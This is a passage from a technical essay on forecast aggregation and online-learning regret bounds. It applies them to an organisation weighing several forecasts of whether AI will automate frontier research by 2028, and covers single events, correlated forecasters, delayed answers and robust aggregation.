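The earlier rain example, in which one forecaster sees only the wind and the other only the air pressure, shows how much accuracy this can lose. Over 1,000 days, the luckier of the two would typically have a total log loss of about 603 nats, and the Bayesian mixture would lose at least as much. A plain average with fixed weights would lose about 567, and somebody who saw both the wind and the pressure would lose about 509. Updating makes things worse here because the two forecasters are equally good,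 but the mixture usually puts most of its weight on whichever has been luckier so far, and so gives up most of the benefit of averaging.

Shared errors, which regret doesn't measure, are a more serious problem for forecasts of AI. Suppose all four forecasters say 70% on each of 100 questions, and only 30 of the events happen. The combined forecast is always 70%, and its total log loss is 95 nats. A forecast of 50% on every question would have had a total log loss of only 69 nats.

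The organisation can protect itself by adding a simple formula, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, to the panel. It starts at 50%, then forecasts roughly the share of past questions on which the event happened. If the event happened on *k* of the first *n* questions, its next forecast is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) shows that over *T* questions, the estimator's total log loss exceeds that of the best constant forecast by at most ln(2√*T*), which is 3.0 nats for 100 questions.

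In this example, the best constant forecast is 30%, with a loss of 61 nats. If the organisation included the estimator as a fifth forecaster with equal weight, the organisation's loss could exceed the estimator's by at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. The organisation's total loss would then be at most 66 nats, compared with 95 without the estimator. The estimator uses no information about AI, but it can correct an error that all four forecasters share once enough outcomes have revealed that error.

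## Which of these guarantees survive when the event happens once?

This organisation cares most about whether AI will carry out all frontier research by the end of 2028. That question will be resolved only once, and much of the planning has to happen before then. Most of the regret theorems still hold for a single event, but several give guarantees so weak that the organisation could get a better one by ignoring its forecasters.

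### One round

Exponential weighting uses its starting weights in the first round, because there are no earlier outcomes to update them with. If there is only one round, the organisation updates the weights after the event, when it has no question left to use them on. With equal starting weights, its forecast is the same as the linear pool's, 38.75%.

The Hedge bound on regret for four forecasters and one round is √(ln 4/2) = 0.83, while regret can never exceed 1 because losses lie between 0 and 1. An organisation that ignored all four forecasters and said 50% would have a squared loss of 0.25 and an absolute loss of 0.5 whatever happened, and its regret could not exceed its loss. The Hedge bound and the aggregating algorithm's limit of 0.69 for squared loss are therefore both weaker than the guarantee from saying 50%.

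The limit for log loss is still ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because it does not depend on the number of rounds. An equally weighted linear pool gives every outcome at least a quarter of the probability that any one forecaster gave it. A said 60%, so the pooled probability would be 15% even if B, C and D had all said 0%. The logarithmic pool and the median would then both be 0%, and the organisation's loss would be infinite if the event happened. This is a reason to prefer the linear pool even for a single event.

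For a yes-or-no event, though, 1.39 nats is a weak guarantee. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats whether or not the event happens, so its regret is at most 0.69. The linear pool's guarantee is more useful when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the organisation asks for the year of the event, and the options are 19 years and "later or never". Giving each of the 20 options 5% leads to a loss of 3.00 nats whatever happens, while the linear pool's loss is at most 1.39 nats above the best forecaster's.

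In the running example, the plain average has a regret of 0.44 nats whether or not the event happens, which is partly a coincidence. Either A or D will turn out to be the best forecaster, so regret depends only on their forecasts and the combined one. The larger of the two possible regrets is smallest when the combined forecast is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95) = 38.7%, which gives a regret of ln 1.55, or 0.44 nats, in both cases. The plain average happens to be almost the same as this forecast. If B and C had both agreed with D, the average would have been 18.75%, with a regret of 1.16 nats if the event happened and 0.16 if it did not.

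A regret of 0.44 nats means that the best forecaster gave the actual outcome 1.55 times the probability that the organisation gave it. The organisation can calculate this figure in advance, but it would be the same whether the true probability was 1% or 99%, so it is no evidence that 38.75% is accurate. The general limit on regret does not ensure a sensible decision either. If A's 60% is right, the limit still allows a combined forecast of 15%, which is below the 20% at which the earlier precaution becomes worth taking.

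### Forecasters who share a view

Regret bounds hold however strongly the forecasters' errors are correlated, but duplicate forecasters reduce the starting weight left for the others. The combined forecast's log loss can exceed D's by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, under equal weights and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, under group weights. If the organisation hired ten more analysts who copied A, equal weighting would leave D with one-fourteenth of the weight and raise this limit to 2.64 nats, while group weighting would keep it at 0.69.

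A different kind of bound deals with duplicates by changing whom the organisation compares itself with. Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, consider forecasters who each appear under several names. If A, B, C and D each had a hundred names, the ordinary limit would rise from ln 4 to ln 400, or 5.99 nats, without adding any opinions. But a quarter of the 400 names would share the best forecaster's record, so a bound that depends on this fraction would still be ln 4.

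For log loss with equal starting weights, the organisation's total loss exceeds the average total loss of any group of forecasters by at most ln(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the group's share of the panel. Chernov and Vovk trace this bound to work by Freund and colleagues in 1997. A, B and C are three-quarters of the panel, so the organisation's loss can exceed their average by at most ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. If the event happens, their average loss is 0.71 nats and the organisation's is 0.95, a difference of 0.24.

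Chernov and Vovk call 1/*ε* the effective number of experts. This differs from the effective number used earlier, which measures how much information correlated forecasters provide. Here a low number means a large share of the panel did well. The number is 4/3 when the organisation compares itself with A, B and C, and 4 when it compares itself with D alone.

These bounds are much less useful for one event under other losses. On a scale of 0 to 1, Chernov and Vovk's main bound on regret relative to the top fraction *ε* is

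2√(*T* ln(1/*ε*)) + 7√*T*,

which is at least 7 for a single round. Harvey, Liaw and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*, improve the bound, but on the same scale their limit is still at least 3.2 for one round. Both results are meant for long records.

A bound relative to the top fraction of a panel also does not protect the organisation against doing much worse than one particular forecaster, as Cohen and Mannor (2017) point out in *Online Learning with Many Experts*. This matters here because only D has different evidence. If D is right and A, B and C are wrong, doing almost as well as those three is little help.

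The guarantee also depends on whether the organisation knows who copies whom. Suppose a panel lists far more names than its *k* distinct forecasters. An organisation that knew the duplicates could run Hedge on one forecaster from each group, with regret of order √(*T* ln *k*). Cohen and Mannor cite a result by Gofer and colleagues that an organisation which has to discover the duplicates as it goes can do no better than order √(*kT*) in the worst case. With ten distinct forecasters, that is about twice as much regret, ignoring constants. A single event leaves no track record that would reveal duplicates, so the organisation has to ask its forecasters for their sources.

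Neither weighting by group nor a bound based on effective numbers helps with an error that all the forecasters share. If all four forecasters give 5% and the event happens, regret is zero even though the loss is 3.00 nats. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator can correct such errors over many questions, but for one event it gives 50%. Including it as a fifth forecaster raises the combined forecast from 5% to 14%, which lowers the loss to 1.97 nats if the event happens and raises it from 0.05 to 0.15 if it does not. The organisation might want that protection, but no outcome will have shown that 14% is better than 5%.

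### From past regret to future accuracy

Regret measures past performance. After 100 questions, the organisation knows that its log loss was close to the best forecaster's, but it wants to know how well its weights will do on the next question. Online-to-batch conversion is the step from past regret to expected future loss. In the standard version, the organisation averages all the sets of weights it has used and applies the average to new questions. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) credits this version to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in 2004, and an earlier one for absolute loss to Blum and colleagues.

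*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) sketches why the conversion works when questions are independent draws from one fixed population. The weights for question *t* depend only on earlier questions, so their expected loss on question *t* equals their expected loss on a future question. Averaged over all *T* questions, this expected loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most the expected regret divided by *T*. If the loss is convex, using the average of the *T* sets of weights gives an expected loss no higher than that average. For four forecasters and 100 questions, the excess under log loss is at most 1.39/100, or 0.014 nats per question.

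Questions about AI are unlikely to meet this condition, because their answers depend on the pace of progress. Suppose each year is equally likely to be fast or slow, regardless of the year before. In a fast year, 80% of the events the organisation asks about happen, and in a slow year 20% do. One forecaster always says 80% and another always says 20%. The organisation asks both of them 20 questions in a year that turns out to be fast.

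By December, the organisation will typically favour the first forecaster by millions to one, and its regret for the year will be at most 0.69 nats, as the theorem requires. But the 20 questions together provide only one observation of what varies from year to year, so the organisation has learned only that this year was fast. If it keeps these weights, its expected log loss on the first question of the next year is 0.92 nats. If it returns to equal weights and forecasts 50%, its expected loss is 0.69 nats.

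Regret bounds hold however outcomes are related, but using them to predict future performance requires further assumptions. In *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, Agarwal and Duchi (2011) prove that such predictions are still possible if dependence between outcomes fades over time and the learner does not change its choices too abruptly. Their proof tests each choice on an outcome several rounds later, when the influence of earlier outcomes has mostly faded. If the pace of AI progress becomes unrelated to its earlier pace only after two years, the organisation gets about one independent test every two years, however many questions it asks.

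Agarwal and Duchi also give an example in which low regret does not predict future performance. A sequence of +1s and −1s usually repeats its last value, and the learner bets that it will. With a 95% chance of a repeat, the learner gains about 900 units over 1,000 rounds, far more than anyone who always made the same bet. But +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run, so every fixed bet has an expected gain of zero, including the one the conversion produces by averaging the learner's bets.

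More recent work keeps the same basic condition. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) drops the requirement that the learning method be stable, and uses exponential weighting as its main example. Its bounds match those for independent data, apart from a term that depends on how fast dependence fades. Online-to-batch conversion can lose some accuracy even with independent data. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) acknowledges that the conversion adds a logarithmic factor to one of its bounds, which Mourtada and Gaïffas had proved to be suboptimal.

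### Answers that arrive too late

An organisation that has to set its 2027 security budget cannot use the answer to a question about the end of 2028. Weinberger and Ordentlich studied delayed answers in 2002. If every answer arrives *τ* rounds late, the best method in the worst case is to run *τ* + 1 separate copies of the forecasting method in rotation, so that each copy has its last answer before its next turn. If a method has regret of at most *f*(*n*) over *n* rounds without delay, the limit with delay is

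(*τ* + 1) *f*(*n*/(*τ* + 1)).

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends this to varying delays by replacing *τ* with the largest number of earlier questions still unanswered when the organisation makes a forecast.

Suppose the organisation asks one question a month for 40 months, and each answer arrives nine months late. It then needs ten copies of the Bayesian mixture, each with a limit of 1.39 nats on its log loss regret. The limit on total regret is 13.9 nats, or 0.35 per question, compared with 0.03 without the delay.

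If every answer arrives after the last forecast, the organisation needs 40 copies and uses each once. Every forecast uses the starting weights because no answer arrives in time to update them. The limits per question are the same as for a single event, 1.39 nats for log loss and 0.83 for Hedge.

Running separate copies is wasteful, since no copy learns from another's questions. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, keep one set of weights and update it whenever an answer arrives. With the best learning rate, their limit for losses between 0 and 1 is

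√((ln *N*)(*T* + 2*D*)/2),

where *D* is the sum of all the delays. If all the answers arrive at the end, *D* is *T*(*T* − 1)/2, so *T* + 2*D* equals *T*². The limit becomes *T*√(ln *N*/2), which for four forecasters is again 0.83 per question.

Delay in learning outcomes does less damage when the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Joulani and colleagues find that delay then adds to regret instead of multiplying it, so the extra regret per question shrinks as the record grows. The organisation cannot rely on this for questions about AI, because their outcomes share a common cause. Even with independent draws, some outcomes have to be known while there are still forecasts to make.

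### One question that matters more than all the others

The Hedge bound assumes that every question has the same range of losses. If losses in a round can range from 0 to *H*, that round adds *ηH*²/8 to the bound, where *η* is the learning rate. Korotin and colleagues use one value of *H* throughout, but the proof treats each round separately, so the stakes can differ. With the best learning rate, the limit on total regret is

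√((ln *N*)(*H*₁² + *H*₂² + … + *H*ₜ²)/2).

Suppose the organisation has four forecasters, 40 questions with a stake of 1 each, and one question with a stake of 1,000. The limit is 832.57. It would be 5.3 without the large question and 832.55 with the large question alone. The 40 small questions therefore make practically no difference, and the organisation has only the guarantee for one round.

The learning rate shows why. The best value for these stakes is 0.0033. At that rate, a forecaster who had the maximum loss on all 40 small questions would still keep 88% of their weight relative to one who had no loss. A rate suited to the small questions would be about 0.53, but the large question would then add roughly 66,000 to the bound, although the most anyone can lose on it is 1,000. These theorems therefore do not give the organisation both fast learning from the small questions and a meaningful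 limit on the large one.

Log loss without stakes has a similar problem. The limit of 1.39 nats applies to the total, so the gap on the most important question can be much larger. In the earlier two-question example, D's weight fell from 25% to 3.2% after one bad forecast. On the next question, the organisation's loss could have exceeded D's by up to ln 31, or 3.4 nats. The total limit still holds because the organisation's loss was lower than D's in the first round. But that earlier advantage matters little if the first question was about a benchmark score and the next is about the end of human AI research.

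### Forecasts that change the outcome

A ministry's forecast can affect whether the event happens. For example, publishing 60% might lead to legislation that lowers the chance of the event to 20%, while publishing 5% might lead to no legislation and leave the chance at 60%. Regret bounds still hold in this case, but regret no longer measures what the ministry lost by not following a different forecaster.

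If the ministry publishes A's 60%, its expected log loss is 0.84 nats. In the same world, with the legislation in force, D's 5% has an expected loss of 0.64. Regret therefore suggests that the ministry should have listened to D. But if it had published D's 5%, there would have been no legislation, and its expected loss would have been 1.82 nats. (An accurate forecast is also not the only thing a ministry wants. It may care more about what the legislation does.)

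Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to deal with this problem. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by following the best alternative throughout, with the world reacting to that alternative. In the example, the ministry's expected policy regret relative to D is 0.84 − 1.82 = −0.98 nats, while its ordinary expected regret is +0.20 nats. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts to the learner.

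No method can keep policy regret low against every possible reaction. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first choice determines every later loss. A learner that starts with one particular option loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does next, while a learner that starts with any other option loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero, because after a bad first choice every alternative loses just as much, but policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A forecast that provokes an irreversible law or a race to build data centres would have much the same effect as that first choice.

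If the effects of past choices soon fade, the learner can limit policy regret by making the same choice for a block of rounds and updating on the block's average loss. With a few fixed options, policy regret then grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), compared with about √*T* for ordinary regret. This guarantee requires many blocks, and the effects of earlier choices must fade between them. For a single event, the organisation has to estimate how people will react to its forecast or keep the forecast private, though its own decisions may still reveal it.

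### Many different one-time questions

Someone might reply that every organisation faces more than one question. A planning office has to forecast whether an export rule will pass, whether a supplier will fail and whether a company will release a model by June. Each happens once, but together they form a sequence, and the regret theorems do not require the questions in a sequence to be similar.

This is correct, and it is a good reason to record forecasters' scores. If the answers arrive in time, an organisation that uses a Bayesian mixture on 100 such questions will have a total log loss within 1.39 nats of its best forecaster's. If it treated every question as unique and reset to equal weights each time, the limit would be 139 nats.

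The reply is a much weaker defence of the 2028 forecast. The benchmark is the forecaster who does best across all the questions, and that person may be good at export rules and know little about AI research. The 2028 question also matters far more than the others, and its answer will arrive after the decisions that depend on it. An office could have an excellent overall record and still be badly wrong on the question that determines whether its plans were any good. Its record would justify favouring A or D on that question only if skill on the other questions carries over, and a regret bound cannot establish that it does.

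The table uses four forecasters with equal starting weights, unless it states otherwise.

| Condition | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Log loss within 1.39 nats of the best forecaster's | The Hedge bound is 0.83 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the weights do not change in time |
| Correlated forecasters | All the regret bounds; group weights lower the limit relative to D to 0.69 nats | Zero regret can accompany a loss of 3.00 nats if everyone makes the same error |
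| Correlated outcomes | Limits on total regret | Past regret does not limit expected future loss unless dependence fades |
| Late answers | A limit that grows with the number of unanswered questions | If every answer comes after the last forecast, the organisation learns nothing in time |
| One stake of 1,000 and 40 stakes of 1 | A limit of about 833 | The small questions give almost no protection on the large one |
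| Forecasts that change the outcome | Limits on ordinary regret | Regret does not show what would have happened after a different forecast |
| Many different one-time questions | Total log loss within 1.39 nats of the best forecaster's, if answers arrive in time | The loss on any particular question can be much further from the best forecaster's |

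## What can be guaranteed for one event when the correlation is unknown?

An organisation with four forecasts of one event and no record of past forecasts cannot estimate how its forecasters' errors are related, but it can still prove some things about the combined forecast in advance. One guarantee holds for every outcome and every correlation, though it only compares the combined forecast with that of a forecaster picked at random. The organisation can guarantee almost nothing about how the combined forecast compares with that of somebody who had seen all the evidence, unless it assumes something about how the pieces of evidence are related.

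### A guarantee for every outcome

Let *m* be the plain average of the forecasts and *y* the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Each forecaster's squared loss can be written as

(*p*ᵢ − *y*)² = (*p*ᵢ − *m*)² + 2(*p*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)².

Averaging over the forecasters removes the middle term, because the differences *p*ᵢ − *m* add up to zero. It follows that

(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)².

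The squared loss of the average forecast is therefore the forecasters' average squared loss minus the spread of their forecasts. If AI does not take over frontier research by the end of 2028, the loss of the organisation's plain average will be 0.193 − 0.043 = 0.150. If it does, the loss will be 0.418 − 0.043 = 0.375. The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so the organisation already knows that the loss of its plain average will be 0.043 lower than the forecasters' average loss.

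The identity has no correlation term, but forecasters who share evidence tend to agree, which makes the gain smaller. The spread of A, B and C alone is only 0.007.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, extend this kind of guarantee to other ways of scoring forecasts, each with a matching pooling rule. For a yes-or-no event, the rule takes each forecaster's loss if the event does not happen minus the loss if it does, averages these differences, and returns the forecast whose difference equals the average. Under squared loss, a forecast of *p* has the difference *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1, so the rule averages probabilities and is the linear pool. Under log loss, the difference is ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), the log odds, so the rule averages log odds and is the logarithmic pool.

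The combined forecast is constructed so that a change of outcome changes its loss and the forecasters' average loss by the same amount. The gain is therefore the same whether or not the event happens. Someone who believed the combined forecast would expect it to have a lower loss than any different forecast, so they would expect a positive gain if the forecasters disagree. Because the gain is the same for both outcomes, it must then be positive for both.

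The same reasoning shows that no other combined forecast gives as strong a guarantee. Anyone who believed the matching forecast would expect a higher loss from any alternative, so every alternative must have a higher loss under at least one outcome.

With the organisation's forecasts, the logarithmic pool of 32.4% has a log loss 0.15 nats below the forecasters' average whether or not the event happens: 1.13 instead of 1.28 if it does, and 0.39 instead of 0.54 if it does not. The linear pool improves on the average by 0.33 nats if the event happens but only 0.05 if it does not. A pooling rule that doesn't match the score can have a higher loss than the average from picking a forecaster at random. If the event happens, the logarithmic pool has a squared loss of 0.457, while the forecasters' average is 0.418.

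Beating a forecaster picked at random is a weak achievement, because it is easier with a bad panel. Suppose the organisation hired a fifth forecaster who was certain the event would happen. The guaranteed gain in squared loss would more than double, from 0.043 to 0.094, but if the event did not happen, the average forecast's loss would rise from 0.150 to 0.260. Even with the guarantee, the organisation could do much worse than its best forecaster, since D's squared loss would be only 0.0025 if the event did not happen.

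### Compared with somebody who knows everything

A much harder standard is to compare a pooling rule with an ideal observer who has seen every forecaster's private evidence and knows how the evidence is related across forecasters. Aggregation regret is the rule's expected loss minus the observer's, in the worst case over all the ways the evidence might be related. The regret in the previous two sections instead compared the organisation with its best forecaster.

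*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) proposed this measure for a single event with no past record. In its model, the forecasters share a starting probability and update it correctly on their own evidence. The organisation sees only the resulting forecasts. Under squared loss, the regret equals the average squared distance between the combined forecast and the ideal observer's forecast. A regret of 0.01 therefore means the combined forecast is typically about 10 percentage points from the ideal one.

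Without any assumption about the correlation, the best possible guarantee is useless. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins land on different sides. One forecaster sees the first coin and another sees the second. Each coin alone is uninformative, so both forecasters correctly say 50%, but somebody who saw both coins would know the answer. If the organisation responds to two forecasts of 50% with a forecast of *h*, its expected squared loss is

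½*h*² + ½(1 − *h*)² = ¼ + (*h* − ½)².

Any pooling rule's worst-case loss is at least 1/4, while the ideal observer's loss is zero. An organisation that always says 50% is never more than 50 percentage points from the ideal forecast, so its regret never exceeds 1/4, and no pooling rule does better in the worst case than ignoring the forecasters.

Arieli and colleagues show that the result is the same if the organisation is compared with somebody who sees only the forecasts, not the coins, but knows how the evidence is related. Suppose each forecaster says either 49% or 51%. In one possible world, matching forecasts mean that the event will happen, and differing forecasts mean that it will not. In another, the reverse is true. Somebody who knows which world this is can tell from the forecasts whether the event will happen, but the organisation can't do much better than forecasting 50%.

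Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give a milder example that is closer to the situation of A, B and C. An event has a starting probability of 50%, and there are three independent pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true outcome 75% of the time. Two forecasters both see one of the pieces, and each also sees a different one of the other two. If the shared piece favours the event and both private pieces count against it, each forecaster's evidence cancels out and both say 50%. But two of the three pieces count against the event, so the right forecast is 25%. If all three pieces point the other way, both forecasters again say 50%, and the right forecast is 75%.

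These two cases together occur 3/16 of the time. Even with unlimited practice, an organisation that knew every figure in the example could not tell from the forecasts alone which of the two cases it was in. This raises the average log loss by only 0.024 nats. The organisation could identify the case by asking the forecasters what they would have said without the shared evidence, because both would answer 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. With other patterns of overlap, an organisation could learn the best way to combine the forecasts, but only by observing many outcomes.

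### What some knowledge of the evidence is worth

The guarantee improves greatly if one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows, and possibly more, even if the organisation can't tell which one it is. The plain average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. This occurs when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50%, while the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. The average is then 25% or 75%, which is 25 points from the right answer.

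Always following the more extreme forecast is even worse. Arieli and colleagues describe a case in which the less informed forecaster sometimes says 20% and the better informed one, having seen a reason for doubt, says 70%. The rule then picks the less informed forecast, and its regret is at least 0.071.

The best rule weights each forecast by 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], or by the square root of this if the two forecasts are more than 40 points apart. Forecasts near 0% or 100% thus get more weight, but not all of it. The rule guarantees a regret of at most (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee less. In the worst case for any rule, one forecaster sometimes says 19% and the other 81%. The ideal forecast is the better informed forecaster's, but either could be the better informed, so the best response is 50%, 31 points from the ideal. This happens 24% of the time, and 0.24 × 0.31² is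 about 0.0225.

If the organisation counted A, B and C as one forecaster who says 50%, and D as another who says 5%, this rule would give 18.7%. That is below the 20% at which the earlier precaution becomes worth taking, while the plain average is 27.5%. But the rule's assumption does not fit here, because each side relies on evidence that the other has not used.

The two forecasters may be better described as having separate evidence, meaning that once it is known whether the event will happen, one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. The ideal observer then needs only the two forecasts and the shared starting probability. An organisation that doesn't know the starting probability can guess that it equals the average of the two forecasts, then use that guess to combine the evidence. For forecasts of 50% and 5%, the guess is 27.5% and the combined forecast is 12.2%. Arieli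 and colleagues find that this method has a regret of 0.0260 and that no method can guarantee a regret below 0.0225.

In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) nearly close that gap with a formula based on log odds, whose regret is just under 0.0226. They also study a harder problem in which even the complete evidence may leave the outcome uncertain. This is more realistic for AI, since nobody could work out from today's evidence exactly what companies will do in 2028. In this harder problem, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee for two forecasters with separate evidence is between 0.0234 and 0.0255. Earlier methods have regrets above 0.03.

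These results for two forecasters do not carry over to a crowd. Suppose thousands of people have separate evidence, and three-quarters of them say 75% while the rest say 25%. If everyone started at 50%, this is the pattern to expect when the event will happen. If everyone started at 70%, then 96% of them would say 75% if the event were coming, so a share of only three-quarters means that it will not happen. The organisation therefore needs to know the starting probability to tell whether these forecasts make the event certain or rule it out.

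Arieli and colleagues build on this example to prove that the best possible regret returns to 1/4 as the number of forecasters grows. Their lower bound for *n* forecasters is 1/4 − 3√(ln *n*/*n*), which is positive only above about 1,000 forecasters, so it does not limit the regret for a panel of four. The regret rises partly because the ideal observer improves, since thousands of separate pieces of evidence nearly settle the question. Forecasters in this model share a starting probability, and asking them for it would remove the problem, but in practice AI forecasters do not share one.

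| What the organisation can assume | Lowest possible worst-case regret | Typical distance from the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the evidence is related | 0.25 | 50 points |
| One of two forecasters knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 | 15 points |
| Two forecasters have separate evidence | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 15 points |
| As above, but all the evidence together may not settle the outcome | 0.0234 to 0.0255 | 15 to 16 points |
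| Very many forecasters have separate evidence | Close to 0.25 | Close to 50 points |
| Forecasters have separate evidence and a known starting probability | 0 | 0 points |

Chen and colleagues consider an organisation that knows, from a long record, how often each forecaster gives each probability. If one forecaster knows everything the other knows, the organisation can tell from the record which one it is, and the regret falls to zero. But if their evidence could be related in any way, the regret is still 1/4.

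### Medians and intervals

In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) study how to combine forecasters' medians or intervals into one number when the outcome must lie within a known range. Without restrictions on the evidence, no rule does better than choosing the middle of the range. They therefore assume that the evidence has diminishing returns, meaning that a forecaster's evidence never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. This excludes the two-coin example, where the second coin is useless alone but decisive once the first is known.

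For medians, the best rule gives a weight of 1/*n* to the average of the forecasters' medians and the rest to the middle of the range of possible dates. Suppose four forecasters' medians average 2033, and the organisation is sure that the event will happen between 2027 and 2060. The combined date is then a quarter of the way from 2043.5 to 2033, or late 2040. If the range runs to 2100 instead, the combined date is late 2055. The organisation's choice of range affects the result far more than the forecasts do. In the worst case, the rule is only slightly better than ignoring the forecasters. With the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its worst-case regret for four forecasters is 0.234, compared with 0.25 for ignoring them.

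Intervals can do slightly better than the middle of the range, but only when the probability they cover is below 1/√*n*, which is 50% for four forecasters. The commonly requested 80% interval therefore gives no advantage in the worst case. For four forecasters, the best interval covers about 27% and gives a regret of 0.212.

Diminishing returns allow a more useful guarantee when forecasters report means. This covers probabilities, since a probability is the mean of a yes-or-no outcome. Song and colleagues report that the plain average is then the best rule in the worst case, with a regret of at most (*n* − 1)/(4*n*) for *n* forecasters, or 0.19 for four. The bound holds because, under diminishing returns, the variances of the individual forecasts add up to at least the variance of the ideal forecast. The earlier example of wind and air pressure barely satisfies the condition, and the plain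 average has a regret of only 0.02 in that example.

Evidence about AI may not have diminishing returns. Measurements of task length indicate what AI systems can do, and company records indicate what companies use them for. Together they might reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone, for example if companies keep human researchers only until AI reaches a certain level.

### Choosing an action when the sources are well understood

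The results so far concern a forecaster's probability and assume nothing about the quality of the evidence. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) instead considers a decision-maker who knows exactly how informative each source is, but not how the sources are correlated, and wants the action with the best guaranteed payoff.

In their main example, half the patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

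A health agency that treats everyone with a cough gets an average payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Fever points towards flu, so an agency that relies only on fever should treat patients without a fever, which gives ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. Neither figure depends on the correlation between the symptoms.

Using both symptoms is risky because the payoff depends on how they are correlated. If the symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease, the best rule is to treat anyone who has a cough or lacks a fever. This gives 8.75, slightly more than using the cough alone. But suppose that every Covid patient without a cough has a fever, and that flu patients without a fever never cough. Under this rule, the same Covid patients then go untreated as when using the cough alone, and an additional tenth of the flu patients are treated, so the payoff falls to 7.5.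 With the most favourable correlation, it would be 10.

De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule using both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. More generally, with two possible states of the world and two actions, relying on the single best source gives the highest guaranteed payoff. This is because any rule produces a treatment rate for Covid patients and one for flu patients. Under the worst correlation, an agency that sees both symptoms can achieve only the pairs of rates it could achieve by using one symptom or randomising between the two. The payoff is a weighted sum of the two rates, so randomising cannot beat using the better symptom alone.

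Using several sources can help when more actions are available. If a second treatment does for flu what the first does for Covid, relying on one symptom for both decisions guarantees a total of 8.5 + 6.5 = 15. Using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17.

The same approach works for a scale of responses. Suppose the agency can choose a conservative, an intermediate or an aggressive treatment, worth 0, 30 and 50 for Covid patients and 0, −20 and −50 for flu patients. It should compare neighbouring options and use the best source for each comparison. The cough is the better guide for choosing between conservative and intermediate, and the absence of fever is the better guide for choosing between intermediate and aggressive. Using both symptoms guarantees 12, while using either alone guarantees 10. With two states and *k* actions,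 the decision-maker never needs more than *k* − 1 sources. With three or more states, even a choice between two actions may require several sources.

When there are two states, at least one rule with the best guarantee always stays within the range of actions that the sources would recommend separately. If every source recommends the precaution, that rule does too. By contrast, the earlier method of multiplying separate evidence turned forecasts of 60%, 50% and 40% into 94%.

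### Does anyone know how good an AI forecaster is?

The organisation's choice about the precaution has two states and two actions, so the theorem seems to apply. The organisation would then follow whichever of A, B, C and D is the best single source and ignore the rest. If it could choose among no precaution, a small one and a large one, it might follow A on whether to start with the small one and D on whether to expand to the large one.

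However, the theorem requires the organisation to know each source's quality, which it doesn't know for forecasts of AI. In the medical example, the agency knows how often people with each disease cough. For D, the organisation would need to know how often D says 5% about events like this one when they are going to happen, and how often when they are not, but D has no such record. The organisation would also need an agreed starting probability, which was 50% in the medical example.

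De Oliveira and colleagues partly address this by allowing the quality of each source to lie within a range. With two states and two actions, the decision-maker should still rely on one source, the one with the best guaranteed value. But this does not help if the range is wide. If a cough and a fever might each be equally common in both diseases, treating everyone gives the best guaranteed value, which is 5. Similarly, if any of the organisation's four forecasters might know nothing about the subject, the organisation gets the best guarantee by ignoring them all and acting on its own starting probability.

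Knowing why forecasters agree doesn't necessarily help either. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that sources that share an origin can have any possible correlation, so knowing that A, B and C all started from METR's measurements doesn't rule out any correlation between them. If the organisation also knew how the three forecasts were related, it could treat them as one source and apply the theorem to that source and D. This supports grouping A, B and C, but the organisation would need to know much more about the group than it does.

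De Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Arieli and three co-authors that, if all the sources are equally good, following one chosen at random is optimal in the worst case. According to Chen and colleagues, this is the only optimal rule when there are many sources. With a threshold of 20%, A, B and C would recommend the precaution and D would not, so the organisation following this rule would take the precaution with a probability of 75%.

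Using a lottery to set policy makes sense only because a yes-or-no action has no intermediate option. Forecasts can be averaged, and under squared loss the identity at the start of this section guarantees that averaging does at least as well as picking a forecaster at random. Even for actions, the case for a lottery depends on the forecasters being equally good, which the organisation does not know.

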